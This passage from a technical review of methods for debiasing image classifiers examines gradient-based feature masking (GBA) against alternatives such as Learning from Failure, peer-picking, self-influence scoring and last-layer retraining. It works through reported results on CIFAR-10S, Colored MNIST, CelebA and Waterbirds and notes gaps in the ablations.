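The complete features weakly and wrongly indicate that the photograph is not greyscale. After naive masking, the remaining features strongly indicate that it is, so the classifier can detect greyscale more easily than before. Full GBA avoids this problem by removing all the evidence for greyscale, and DomainDrop avoids it by scoring channels against the true domain.

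It is less clear that these retained features cause the 1.45-point gap. Most images the discriminator gets wrong are probably bias-conflicting, such as greyscale horses. In a greyscale horse image, the features that indicate greyscale appear with the label "horse", which contradicts the shortcut. Keeping those features could weaken the shortcut instead of strengthening it.

The loss of class features may matter more. If the discriminator predicts "colour" for one of the few greyscale horses because it detects a horse, GBA-n hides the horse features and the classifier learns less from that image. That would explain why GBA-n matches full GBA on aligned images but does worse on conflicting ones.

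### Ten colours and nonlinear discriminators

The derivation assumes a linear discriminator. If a nonlinear one still has final logits s and −s, the algebra holds with the gradient of s in place of the fixed weight wᵢ. However, the gradient measures the effect of a slight change in a feature, while the mask sets the feature to zero. The evidence for colour may increase both when a feature is raised slightly and when it is set to zero. GBA would then mask that feature and make the true attribute easier to recognise.

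With ten colours the algebra fails, and full GBA can also keep bias features. For example, if the discriminator misclassifies a yellow digit as orange, GBA keeps a feature that responds to all warm colours, even though that feature reveals a lot about the true colour.

Colored MNIST would therefore have been a better test of the mask condition. Kurmi and colleagues report the ablation only for CIFAR-10S, where the two-attribute derivation may explain the benefit even if wrong predictions don't come from class features.

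### Correct predictions based on class cues

The plots of Kurmi and colleagues are evidence against their premise about correct predictions. Under full GBA, the discriminator's outputs look as if it identifies the animal and predicts that animal's usual colour. Suppose it does the same in training, and is right on 95% of the aligned images and 5% of the conflicting ones. Then 99.7% of its correct predictions are on aligned images, where class cues are enough to predict the colour. Kumar and colleagues' lemma gives another reason to expect the discriminator to use those cues. GBA would then mostly hide features of the animals themselves, at the stage that Kurmi and colleagues present as successful debiasing.

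They reply that masking protects class features from the adversarial loss. This reply works only if GBA computes that loss from the masked features, which is one of the two readings of the paper.

On that reading, the reply explains the ablation better than the assumption about correct predictions does. GBA-n masks some features in every image and achieves most of the accuracy gain without checking the predictions. GBA-c leaves every feature unmasked in the images the discriminator gets wrong. The discriminator's loss has its largest gradients on those images, so the adversarial loss can do the most damage there, which could be why GBA-c has the lowest accuracy of the three.

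But the same explanation makes the mask condition less important. Any mask that shields features from the adversarial loss would help, and so might a smaller adversarial weight λ. If about half the gradients are positive, GBA blocks the reversed gradient for about half the features of each image. Kurmi and colleagues don't compare GBA with adversarial training at several values of λ, so part of the gain could come from a weaker adversary.

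### Random masks of equal size

Masking random features would show whether the choice of features matters. Random masking is a form of dropout, which can improve accuracy on its own, and random dropping accounted for more than half of DomainDrop's gain on PACS. Kurmi and colleagues don't report this control in the paper or on its project page.

A fair control would remove as many features from each image as GBA does, but choose them at random, because the number of positive products varies between images. It would also use the same adversarial loss. If random masks reached about 91% mean accuracy, the discriminator would explain little of the gain from naive masking.

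Other researchers have run this kind of test. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RSC, which masks the features with the largest gradients for the correct class. When half the features were removed, these gradient-based masks beat masks of the most active features, and both beat random masks. The heat-map masks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also beat random ones by a wide margin on digits with a blue square. In SWiFT's skin-tone test, however, a random mask achieved about half the fairness gain.

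These results don't settle the question for GBA. Huang and colleagues take gradients from the classifier itself and always remove the largest ones. GBA takes them from a discriminator that may be responding to either colour or class, and uses only their signs.

### Masks without adversarial training

Another missing control is to keep the masks and turn off the adversarial loss. The discriminator would still learn to predict colour and supply gradients for the mask, but the encoder would no longer receive a reversed gradient. If the bias gap stayed close to zero, the masks alone would be enough to debias the classifier. If it returned to around 12 points, the adversarial loss would be doing the debiasing while the masks preserved accuracy.

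The published figures are not enough to distinguish these cases. Adversarial training without a mask closes 97% of the gap left by ordinary training, so almost no bias remained for GBA to remove. GBA's main measurable contribution on CIFAR-10S is higher accuracy at a similarly small gap.

### Information in the pattern of zeros

A mask can also reveal information through which features it removes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this for masks that hide parts of an image. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I be mutual information. Then

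I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information the masked image provides when the mask is already known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would add when the masked image is already known. If the filling value shows exactly which pixels are missing, the mask adds nothing, so the last term is zero and all the class information in the mask reaches the network.

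Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure how much information about an image's class a mask can carry. They computed masks with several methods for explaining a network's predictions, then trained a new network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. This network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

Even a simple choice of features can reveal a label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector can encode the class by keeping a single feature if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a selector that learned to encode its digit prediction in the mask. In both cases, training rewards the selector for helping a predictor. GBA doesn't train its discriminator to help the classifier, but its rule can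 still leak information.

With a linear two-way discriminator, GBA's mask reveals the true attribute, even if the encoder has removed all colour information from the features. The classifier could use the mask during training to recover the shortcut, which gives the right label for 95% of the images. GBA-n's mask reveals only the discriminator's prediction. Either mask's pattern is harder to read when some features are already zero before masking.

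Such a leak could even help if GBA drops the mask at test time. GBA would then supply bias information only during training, as BAdd does on purpose, but without refitting the final layer as BAdd does. In that case, full GBA would beat GBA-n on conflicting images because its mask conveys the true attribute rather than because it picks better features. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

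The simplest check is to train a predictor on GBA's masks alone and see how well it identifies colour and class. The next is to replace the hidden features with values other than zero. *Hide&Seek* (2026) draws random replacements from each feature's distribution and reports no leakage, even when features are highly correlated. If GBA kept its advantage with such replacements, the pattern of zeros could not explain it.

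A third check would keep the leak but stop using the discriminator to select features. Every colour image would get the same random mask, and every greyscale image would get the complement of that mask. If this version matched full GBA, the benefit would come from the bias labels that the masks convey, and the discriminator's gradients would be unnecessary.

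## How good must the bias predictor be?

GBA can check its discriminator's predictions only because every training image has a bias label. Without such labels, a biased model has to replace the discriminator. That model is trained on class labels, so its prediction can only count as correct if it predicted the right class.

### What an error means without bias labels

If a discriminator labels a greyscale horse from the skewed photographs "colour", GBA treats the error as a response to the horse and keeps the features behind it. If a biased model labels the same picture "deer", it has probably responded to the lack of colour, so the features behind that error carry the bias and should be masked. Using a biased model in GBA without changing the rule would keep the greyscale features and mask the horse features.

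| Photograph | Biased model's answer | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour horse | horse | colour, shape or both |
| Greyscale horse | deer | lack of colour |
| Greyscale horse | horse | shape |

The last row shows the failure to avoid. A biased model that recognises greyscale horses no longer marks them as bias-conflicting. The model therefore has to misclassify examples like these, even though its nominal task is to classify them correctly.

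### Generalised cross-entropy

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains its biased model with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers designed for datasets with wrong labels. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The gradient of GCE is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, so an example counts for less when the network gives its correct class a low probability.

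Nam and colleagues use q = 0.7. The table shows how strongly one example then pulls on the score of its correct class:

| Probability of the correct class | Factor p^0.7 | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with GCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The example at 0.01 produces a gradient ten times as large as the one at 0.9 under cross-entropy, but less than half as large under GCE. The example at 0.1 still produces a larger gradient than the easy one, so GCE downweights only the confident mistakes. Once the network has begun to use colour, it gives the greyscale horses low probabilities, and they then do much less to correct its reliance on colour.

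The method relies on the shortcut being easier to learn than the class. *Learning from Failure* shows this for colours and image corruptions, and *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) gives a medical example. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which dataset each X-ray came from, while one trained to identify the dataset showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

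### From errors to weights

Learning from Failure trains the biased model and the final classifier side by side. It doesn't sort examples into right and wrong, but gives each one a weight in the classifier's loss:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased model and the classifier on that example. Suppose the biased model gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 for a colour horse and 0.05 for a greyscale one, while the classifier gives 0.6 and 0.4. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.77, so the greyscale horse counts more than eight times as much as the colour one.

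If the biased model has memorised the greyscale horse and gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, that example's weight falls to 0.10, about the same as the colour horse's. Training the classifier then puts no extra emphasis on the examples that break the shortcut.

Nam and colleagues tested this failure by training the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy. The figures are accuracy on unbiased test images after training with 99% skew:

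| Biased model | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| Trained with cross-entropy | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| Trained with GCE | 74.0% | 41.4% |

Almost all of the benefit of debiasing depends on how the biased model was trained. On Colored MNIST, a biased model trained with cross-entropy correctly classified about half of the digits whose color conflicted with the usual color for their class, while one trained with generalized cross-entropy (GCE) performed close to chance on them.

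### Keeping the biased model biased

GCE only slows memorisation down. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, go further with a technique called peer-picking. They train two biased models that differ only in their random starting weights, and call a model confident about an example when its probability for the correct class exceeds a threshold. For each training example there are three cases:

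1. If both models are confident, the example is probably bias-aligned, and both learn from it as usual.
2. If neither is confident, the example may be bias-conflicting, and both skip it.
3. If only one is confident, it has probably memorised a conflicting example. It takes a step that raises its loss on that example, in order to forget it.

An example's score is 1 minus the average probability the two models give to its correct class. Zhao and colleagues also average the scores over all epochs, because a conflicting example that stands out early in training may not stand out at the end. They flag high-scoring examples as conflicting and train the final classifier with a loss that gives the flagged and unflagged groups roughly equal total influence.

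They held this second stage fixed and changed only the biased model, which makes theirs the most direct evidence on how good the biased model has to be. "Found" is the share of the truly conflicting training examples that each version flagged:

| Biased model | Colored MNIST, found | Colored MNIST, accuracy | CelebA, found | CelebA, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | – | 73.6% | – | 77.4% |
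| Cross-entropy | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.5% | 78.9% |
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | 2.2% | 58.9% | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| GCE | 23.4% | 76.6% | 16.9% | 84.2% |
| GCE, averaged over epochs | 45.7% | 86.3% | 27.3% | 86.2% |
| Peer-picking, averaged over epochs | 84.8% | 89.5% | 50.0% | 89.1% |

A poor biased model can be worse than none. On Colored MNIST, using the cross-entropy model lowered accuracy by 24 points compared with ordinary training. The training set has about 1,200 conflicting digits, so a model that finds 0.8% of them flags about ten. The second stage then has to balance those ten against nearly 60,000 others, and ten examples are too few for a network to learn the shapes of the digits.

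Past a certain point, though, better flagging helps less. Flagging 85% of the conflicting digits instead of 46% raised accuracy by only 3.2 points. On CelebA, peer-picking missed half of the conflicting faces, and about a fifth of the faces it flagged were not conflicting, yet accuracy still rose by nearly 12 points over ordinary training. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, replacing the flags with true bias labels raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.3% on CelebA and from 86.1% to 87.9% on Waterbirds.

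Most of peer-picking's advantage comes from skipping uncertain examples, which one model can do alone. The second model added 0.6 points on Colored MNIST and 1.2 on CelebA. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) presents a related method that trains a group of GCE models on varied data and combines their predictions.

The threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, the models learn from conflicting examples, and if it is too high, they skip difficult aligned examples, which then end up among the flagged ones. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. They report good results on Colored MNIST over a range of values around 0.5, but there is no direct way to check the threshold on a new dataset without bias labels.

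### Is plain cross-entropy always too weak?

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, look for conflicting examples by estimating how much the loss on each example would rise if it were missing from the training set. A greyscale horse should score high, since the other horses barely help a colour-reliant network recognise it. They compute the scores from a network trained for five epochs with GCE, and keep the top 100 examples of each class that three separately trained networks agree on. Then they briefly fine-tune an already trained classifier, with extra emphasis on this set.

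Their ablation changes the loss that trains the scoring network. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces, with age as the class and gender as the bias attribute, and only 0.5% of its training images are conflicting. The figures are accuracy on the minority group for BFFHQ and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, with standard errors over three runs:

| Loss for the scoring network | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
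| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 63.07 ± 2.32% | 74.72 ± 1.14% |
| Cross-entropy | 62.73 ± 3.71% | 88.73 ± 0.45% |
| GCE | 65.80 ± 3.12% | 89.67 ± 0.38% |
| Two other losses for wrong labels | 66.20 ± 0.53% and 67.73 ± 1.99% | 89.46 ± 0.36% and 89.72 ± 0.41% |

Cross-entropy brought no improvement on BFFHQ, and Jung and colleagues write that it fails there. But its 3.1-point difference from GCE is smaller than either standard error, so we can't conclude from three runs that GCE is better. On Waterbirds, cross-entropy gained 14.0 points and GCE gained 15.0.

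This seems to contradict Nam and colleagues, who found cross-entropy useless. A likely explanation is training length. Jung and colleagues stop after five epochs, before the network has learned much about the class, and show that detection gets less precise as training continues, whereas Nam and colleagues train their biased model throughout. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, early stopping did slightly better than GCE on CelebA but much worse on Colored MNIST.

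A more biased scoring network doesn't always detect bias-conflicting examples better. Jung and colleagues compared scores from a deliberately biased network with ordinary self-influence by measuring the share of top-ranked examples that were truly conflicting. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting digits, the biased network raised this share from 32% to 92%, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same skew, it lowered the share from 63% to 38%.

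The fine-tuning works even when the bias predictor makes many mistakes. On Waterbirds, only 64% of the examples that the fine-tuning emphasised were truly conflicting, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 15 points. That share is still far higher than the 5% in the whole training set.

### Biased towards the wrong thing

A strongly biased model can also mislead if it has learned something other than the unwanted shortcut. A reviewer of the paper by Nam and colleagues objected that quickly learned cues are not always the unwanted ones. If the task is to name the colour of a digit, for example, colour is the class and the digit is the nuisance. Someone has to know which cue is unwanted, so the method uses human knowledge. Nam and colleagues partly accept this in the published paper, where they describe the knowledge as a yes-or-no judgement about whether the bias is the kind that networks learn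 first.

When the skew is mild, a bias model can misjudge which images conflict with the bias, and debiasing can then reduce accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 30% conflicting images, Jung and colleagues measured 65.6% accuracy for ordinary training and 60.6% for Learning from Failure. With no link between object and corruption, the figures were 76.0% and 63.4%. With no shortcut to learn, the biased model presumably learned the easy objects, and its errors marked pictures that were merely difficult. On NICO, a set of animal photographs in varied surroundings, Learning from Failure also did worse than ordinary training, with 34.6% against 39.6%.

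Two shortcuts can cause a different problem, in which the classifier avoids the stronger one but relies on the weaker. Zhao and colleagues reproduce results for digits with one colour on the left, which matches the digit 99% of the time, and another on the right, which matches 95% of the time. After Learning from Failure, the classifier scored 98.6% when only the left colour was wrong and 4.7% when only the right one was, apparently because the biased model had captured the left colour. The method of Zhao and colleagues scored 96.1% and 89.7% on those digits, but only 24.3% when both colours were wrong.

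Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, argue that the first features a network learns are not necessarily the biased ones. The network may adapt to the bias at any point in training, and a loss that reinforces what it learns first could prevent it from adapting later. They therefore train an ordinary network and look for the epoch at which the bias influences it most.

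At each epoch, Nahon and colleagues average the features of the correctly classified examples in each class and draw a boundary halfway between each pair of averages. They measure how far each misclassified example lies on the wrong side. Suppose the average deer is at 0 on some axis and the average horse at 10, so the boundary is at 5. A greyscale horse at 2 is 3 units on the wrong side. Later in training it may move to 4, and eventually to 9 as the network memorises it. They choose the epoch at which the average distance, scaled by the size of the class averages, is greatest, and treat the examples misclassified at that epoch as bias-conflicting.

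This removes the assumption about timing but still assumes that whatever pulls an example strongly towards the wrong class is bias. A horse photographed from behind, with only its ears visible, might be strongly misclassified as a deer even without bias.

### Pairing examples to find class features

The methods described so far use the biased model only to identify examples. Suppressing or strengthening features also requires identifying which features made those examples unusual.

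*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes in Bias-Contrastive Pair* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses a biased model to match a bias-aligned example with a bias-conflicting one of the same class, such as a colour image of a horse with a greyscale one. Because the two images differ in colour, the features they share that also help to identify the class should describe the animal. The method then directs the classifier to the regions of the bias-aligned image where such features are present but under-used. Unlike GBA, which suppresses bias features, this method strengthens class features.

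If the biased model mistakes a hard-to-recognise colour horse for a conflicting example, the pair will consist of two colour horses, which share their colour as well as their shape. Colour helps to identify the class in the skewed data, so the guidance could lead the classifier to rely on this shortcut.

### One gradient step on misclassified images

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, work from the errors of a finished classifier, which serves as its own biased model. They need a held-out set with class labels but no bias labels, and they never change the classifier's weights. For the class "waterbird", the procedure is:

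1. Crop patches from the images that the classifier labels "waterbird", and express the features of each patch as a sum of about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. All quantities are zero or positive, so a concept can be present or absent but never negative.
2. Collect the errors. False negatives are waterbirds that the classifier missed, and false positives are landbirds that it labelled "waterbird".
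3. For each error, compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the features a, and take one step towards the correct answer: a′ = a − d∇L. Set any negative values to zero.
4. Express a and a′ in terms of the concepts, and note which ones the step switched on or off.
5. Score each concept by how consistently the step adds it to false negatives and removes it from false positives.

A picture of a missed waterbird should still contain waterbird features, but it often lacks the sea. A landbird labelled "waterbird" lacks those features and probably has the sea behind it. If the step switches on the "sea" concept in 30 of 40 false negatives and switches it off in 12 of 20 false positives, with no changes in the other direction, the concept's score is the average of 0.75 and 0.60, or 0.675. Vitry and colleagues treat every concept scoring above 0.55 as bias.

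This reasoning fails when something other than the shortcut causes an error. For example, if reeds hide half of a waterbird, the image is missing evidence about the bird, and the gradient step may add a concept for beaks. Averaging over many errors helps only if the shortcut causes most of them.

The step is also very large (d = 20,000). It probably outweighs the original features, so that the result depends mainly on the signs of the gradients. The method would then be closer to GBA's use of signs than the phrase "one gradient step" suggests. Vitry and colleagues found that the reliability of the scores increased with d, then levelled off.

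### What suppression did to the weakest groups

At test time, Vitry and colleagues subtract the flagged concepts from the features of every image and rescale the remainder to its original length. There is no condition, so an image without the shortcut gets the same treatment. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

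| Classifier and held-out set | No suppression | Flagged concepts | Random concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, same skew in the held-out set | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, no skew in the held-out set | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Colored MNIST, different skew in the held-out set | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
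| Unbiased digit classifier, skewed held-out set | 88.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| Unbiased digit classifier, no skew in the held-out set | 88.3% | 75.5% | 81.5% |

The Waterbirds result is strong. Average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, and removing random concepts didn't help the worst group. The flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds.

The random-suppression control is less conclusive on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy has a spread of ±17.9 points, which Vitry and colleagues describe as a standard error. Ten percentages can't vary enough to produce a standard error that large, so it must be a standard deviation. If the other spreads are also standard deviations, the advantage over random suppression is about 1.4 standard errors on CelebA, compared with nearly 7 on Waterbirds. The improvement over no suppression is clear on both datasets.

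The CelebA concepts were also only weakly related to gender. They showed hair length, lips, eye make-up and, in one case, blond hair, which is the target class. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over too much of the face for small patches to capture. The worst group may have benefited because several concepts carried some information about gender.

Colored MNIST is the most instructive failure because its concepts did match the colours. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy with all three held-out sets, although by less than random suppression did. With the unskewed set, accuracy halved, even though the scores had identified colour well. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network had entangled colour with digit shape, so removing colour also removed some information about shape.

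The last two rows show what happens when the method flags concepts wrongly. The unbiased classifier had no shortcut to remove, but the method still flagged one or two concepts on average, and suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 to 13 points. None of these concepts scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have left the classifier unchanged. Vitry and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.55 by comparing the scores with the known biases of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, which can't be done when the bias is unknown.

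## Do the gains hold across benchmarks and against other methods?

GBA reaches 92.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10S with almost no bias gap, but a method that suppresses no features does equally well there. Kurmi and colleagues compared GBA with this method and several others on CIFAR-10S, CIFAR-I, Colored MNIST and CelebA. The method closest to GBA in performance varies by dataset.

### A separate classifier for each domain

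One method, domain-independent training by Wang and colleagues, matches GBA on CIFAR-10S. It uses one encoder but gives each value of the bias attribute, called a domain, its own classifier. During training, each image updates only the classifier for its domain, colour or greyscale. At test time the network adds the two classifiers' scores for each class, so it needs no bias label.

Adding the two classifiers' scores cancels the skew. Suppose the shapes in a photograph favour "deer" by 1 point in each classifier. The colour classifier was trained on 19 horses for every deer, which in an ideal case adds about 2.9 points (the natural logarithm of 19) in favour of "horse". The greyscale classifier adds the same amount in favour of "deer". The total favours "deer" by 2 points, whether the photograph is in colour or greyscale.

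| Training | CIFAR-10S, mean accuracy | CIFAR-10S, bias gap | CIFAR-I, mean accuracy | CIFAR-I, bias gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.43% | 12.45 | 78.67% | 18.55 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.49% | 21.69 | 71.93% | 30.14 |
| Adversarial, no mask | 86.80% | 0.37 | 80.63% | 9.78 |
| Domain-independent | 92.12% | 0.52 | 83.26% | 10.25 |
| GBA | 92.00% | 0.10 | 84.41% | 9.35 |

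The difference in accuracy between GBA and domain-independent training on CIFAR-10S is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also seems fair to domain-independent training, since Wang and colleagues had reported that it reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10S and 83.5% on their ImageNet variant.

GBA has a clearer lead in accuracy on CIFAR-I, but about half of the original bias gap remains, and its gap is within the error bars of plain adversarial training. Some of the remaining gap may not come from the shortcut. When a class has only 250 ImageNet pictures among its 5,000 training images, the network has little chance to learn how such pictures look, and suppressing features can't supply the missing variety. Greyscale images are less of a problem because they show the same kinds of picture without the colour.

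Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. A likely reason is that neither dataset fits the method's assumption that the bias attribute nearly determines the class. In CIFAR-10S, five classes are mostly in colour and five mostly in greyscale, so knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty about the class only from 3.3 bits to 2.6. A biased model trained to predict the class therefore has to learn shapes as well, and its errors no longer identify the bias-conflicting images.

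### Ten colours

On Colored MNIST, the comparison includes Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. It divides the training data into groups by class and bias attribute, and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on aligned groups and 0.9 on conflicting ones, while another has 0.3 on every group. With 95% aligned data, the first is better under ordinary training, which minimises average loss, because its average is only 0.14, but the second is better under Group DRO because its highest group loss is 0.3 rather than 0.9.

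| Training | 95% skew | 98% skew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.63% | 62.29% |
| Domain-independent | 65.82% | 45.39% |
| Filter-Drop | 78.44% | 62.31% |
| Adversarial, no mask | 80.35% | 64.83% |
| REPAIR | 82.51% | 72.86% |
| Group DRO | 84.50% | 76.30% |
| Learning from Failure | 85.39% | 80.48% |
| GBA | 87.92% | 79.11% |

GBA leads at 95% skew but trails Learning from Failure at 98%, by less than GBA's error bar of 1.6 points. GBA also uses bias labels for every training image, while Learning from Failure uses none. Nam and colleagues tested Learning from Failure at up to 99.5% skew, where it scored 63.39%, but the GBA results stop at 98%.

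The figures for ordinary training, REPAIR (which resamples the data), Group DRO and Learning from Failure match those of Nam and colleagues exactly, including the error bars. Kurmi and colleagues presumably copied them, so differences in training could explain part of GBA's lead at 95%.

GBA's gain over adversarial training is more secure, at 7.6 and 14.3 points. It is also larger than on CIFAR-10S, even though the simple justification for GBA's rule with two attributes doesn't apply to ten colours. But choosing features to suppress doesn't guarantee success here, since Filter-Drop, an earlier method that drops filters tied to the bias attribute, barely improved on ordinary training.

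Domain-independent training fails badly with ten colours. At 95% skew, each colour's classifier is trained on about 33 examples of each digit that rarely appears in that colour, and at 98% on only about 13.

### Heavy makeup and hair colour

CelebA tests the methods on a skew that occurs naturally:

| Training | Makeup, aligned | Makeup, conflicting | Makeup, gap | Hair, aligned | Hair, conflicting | Hair, gap |
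| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.44% | 31.46% | 60.98 | 90.58% | 57.35% | 33.23 |
| Adversarial, no mask | 92.07% | 33.79% | 58.28 | 93.40% | 62.75% | 30.65 |
| Learning from Failure | 83.85% | 45.54% | 38.31 | 88.85% | 80.24% | 8.61 |
| Domain-independent | 79.88% | 43.24% | 36.64 | 90.97% | 79.25% | 11.72 |
| Group DRO | 79.28% | 46.24% | 33.04 | 89.68% | 81.41% | 8.27 |
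| GBA | 81.49% | 49.79% | 31.70 | 90.67% | 83.28% | 7.39 |

Kurmi and colleagues report a gap of 7.44 points for domain-independent training on hair colour, almost the same as GBA's. But the accuracies they report imply a gap of 11.72 points, which is the figure in the table.

GBA's best result on real photographs is for hair colour, where accuracy on conflicting faces rises by 26 points over ordinary training and accuracy on aligned faces doesn't fall. On makeup, more than a third of the reduction in the accuracy gap between the two groups comes from an 11-point loss on aligned faces. GBA still classifies only about half of the conflicting faces correctly, even though the task has only two possible answers.

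On CelebA, unlike on CIFAR-10S, adversarial training alone leaves most of the gap. It reduces the gap by less than 3 points on either task, and adding GBA reduces it by more than 23 further points. The masks, or their combination with the adversarial loss, therefore clearly contribute to the debiasing. Determining whether the mask condition is responsible would require an ablation on CelebA.

Kurmi and colleagues summarise the CelebA results as gains of 3 and 9 points in accuracy and 7 and 1.2 points in bias gap. They attribute all four to a comparison with the adversarial method, but only the accuracy gains match it. The gap gains match a comparison with Learning from Failure:

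| GBA's advantage over | Makeup, accuracy | Hair, accuracy | Makeup, gap | Hair, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 2.7 | 8.9 | 26.6 | 23.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

The mixed summary understates GBA's effect on the adversarial method's gap and doesn't show how small GBA's accuracy lead over Learning from Failure is. On makeup, that lead disappears if one uses the figures from Nam and colleagues, who reported 66.20% mean accuracy for Learning from Failure, compared with GBA's 65.64%. They also reported 50.24% on conflicting faces for Group DRO, compared with GBA's 49.79%. All of these differences are within the error bars.

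Kurmi and colleagues also write that GBA is on average 5 points more accurate than Learning from Failure, the second-best method. The average lead across the six comparisons in the tables is 4.9 points. But GBA leads by about 12.5 points on each of the two CIFAR datasets, where Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training, and by an average of only 1.1 points in the other four comparisons.

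### Retraining the last layer

Comparing feature suppression with last-layer retraining (DFR) is a stronger test. DFR keeps the encoder of an ordinarily trained network unchanged and fits a new final layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. In the horse and deer example, this set would contain as many greyscale horses as colour ones, so relying on colour would no longer help.

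The method assumes that the encoder has already learned the animals' shapes and that the old final layer gives them too little weight. The new layer may give colour features a weight near zero, which resembles a mask. But it learns its weights from balanced data, so nobody has to use a bias predictor to infer which features to remove.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) includes results for CPT, a 2024 method that uses bias labels and has some of the highest scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) introduced GERNE, which also works without masking. GERNE compares the gradients from an ordinary batch and a more balanced one, then moves further in the direction of the balanced batch.

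The table also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network briefly, gives more weight to the examples it misclassifies, and trains again. NSF, the method in *Let Samples Speak*, suppresses features. The last row is the test-time concept suppression of Vitry and colleagues. All figures are worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Use of bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
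| CPT | yes | 93.5% | 92.0% | *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | Vitry and colleagues |
| GERNE | training and tuning | 90.2% | 92.0% | Asaad and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set only | 92.9% | 88.3% | Vitry and colleagues |
| GERNE | tuning only | 90.2% | 86.3% | Asaad and colleagues |
| JTT | tuning only | 86.7% | 81.1% | Vitry and colleagues |
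| NSF | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | *Let Samples Speak* |
| GERNE | none | 89.9% | 74.2% | Asaad and colleagues |
| Concept suppression at test time | none | 63.8% | 53.8% | Vitry and colleagues |

The highest scores with bias labels are about 93% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, and they come from methods that don't use a bias predictor to mask features. Vitry and colleagues attribute their method's low scores to using neither bias labels nor retraining. They also used a smaller network for Waterbirds than the one used for the figures they quote for other methods.

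GBA has no Waterbirds result, but its CelebA figures imply a worst-group accuracy of at most 83.3% on hair colour, because the worst group can't score higher than the average of the conflicting groups. That looks low for a method with full bias labels, though the test conditions could explain much of the shortfall. In the GBA experiments, Group DRO scored only 81.4% on conflicting faces, so its worst-group accuracy was at least 7 points below the 88.9% in the table.

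One method's score can vary more between papers than different methods' scores vary within a paper, so a lead of two or three points between methods from different papers is weak evidence that one is better. For Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, Asaad and colleagues report 78.6%, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* reports 86.5%, and Vitry and colleagues report 91.4%.

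### Suppression and rebalancing in one experiment

NSF allows a more direct comparison, because its ablation tests feature suppression and rebalancing on the same network. It works as follows:

1. Average the features of each class.
2. Split each class into examples closest to their own class average and examples closest to another one.
3. Average these two groups with equal weight, to estimate where the class would lie without the skew.
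4. Learn one multiplier for each feature, so that every example moves towards its class's estimated position.
5. Retrain the final layer on equal numbers from both groups.

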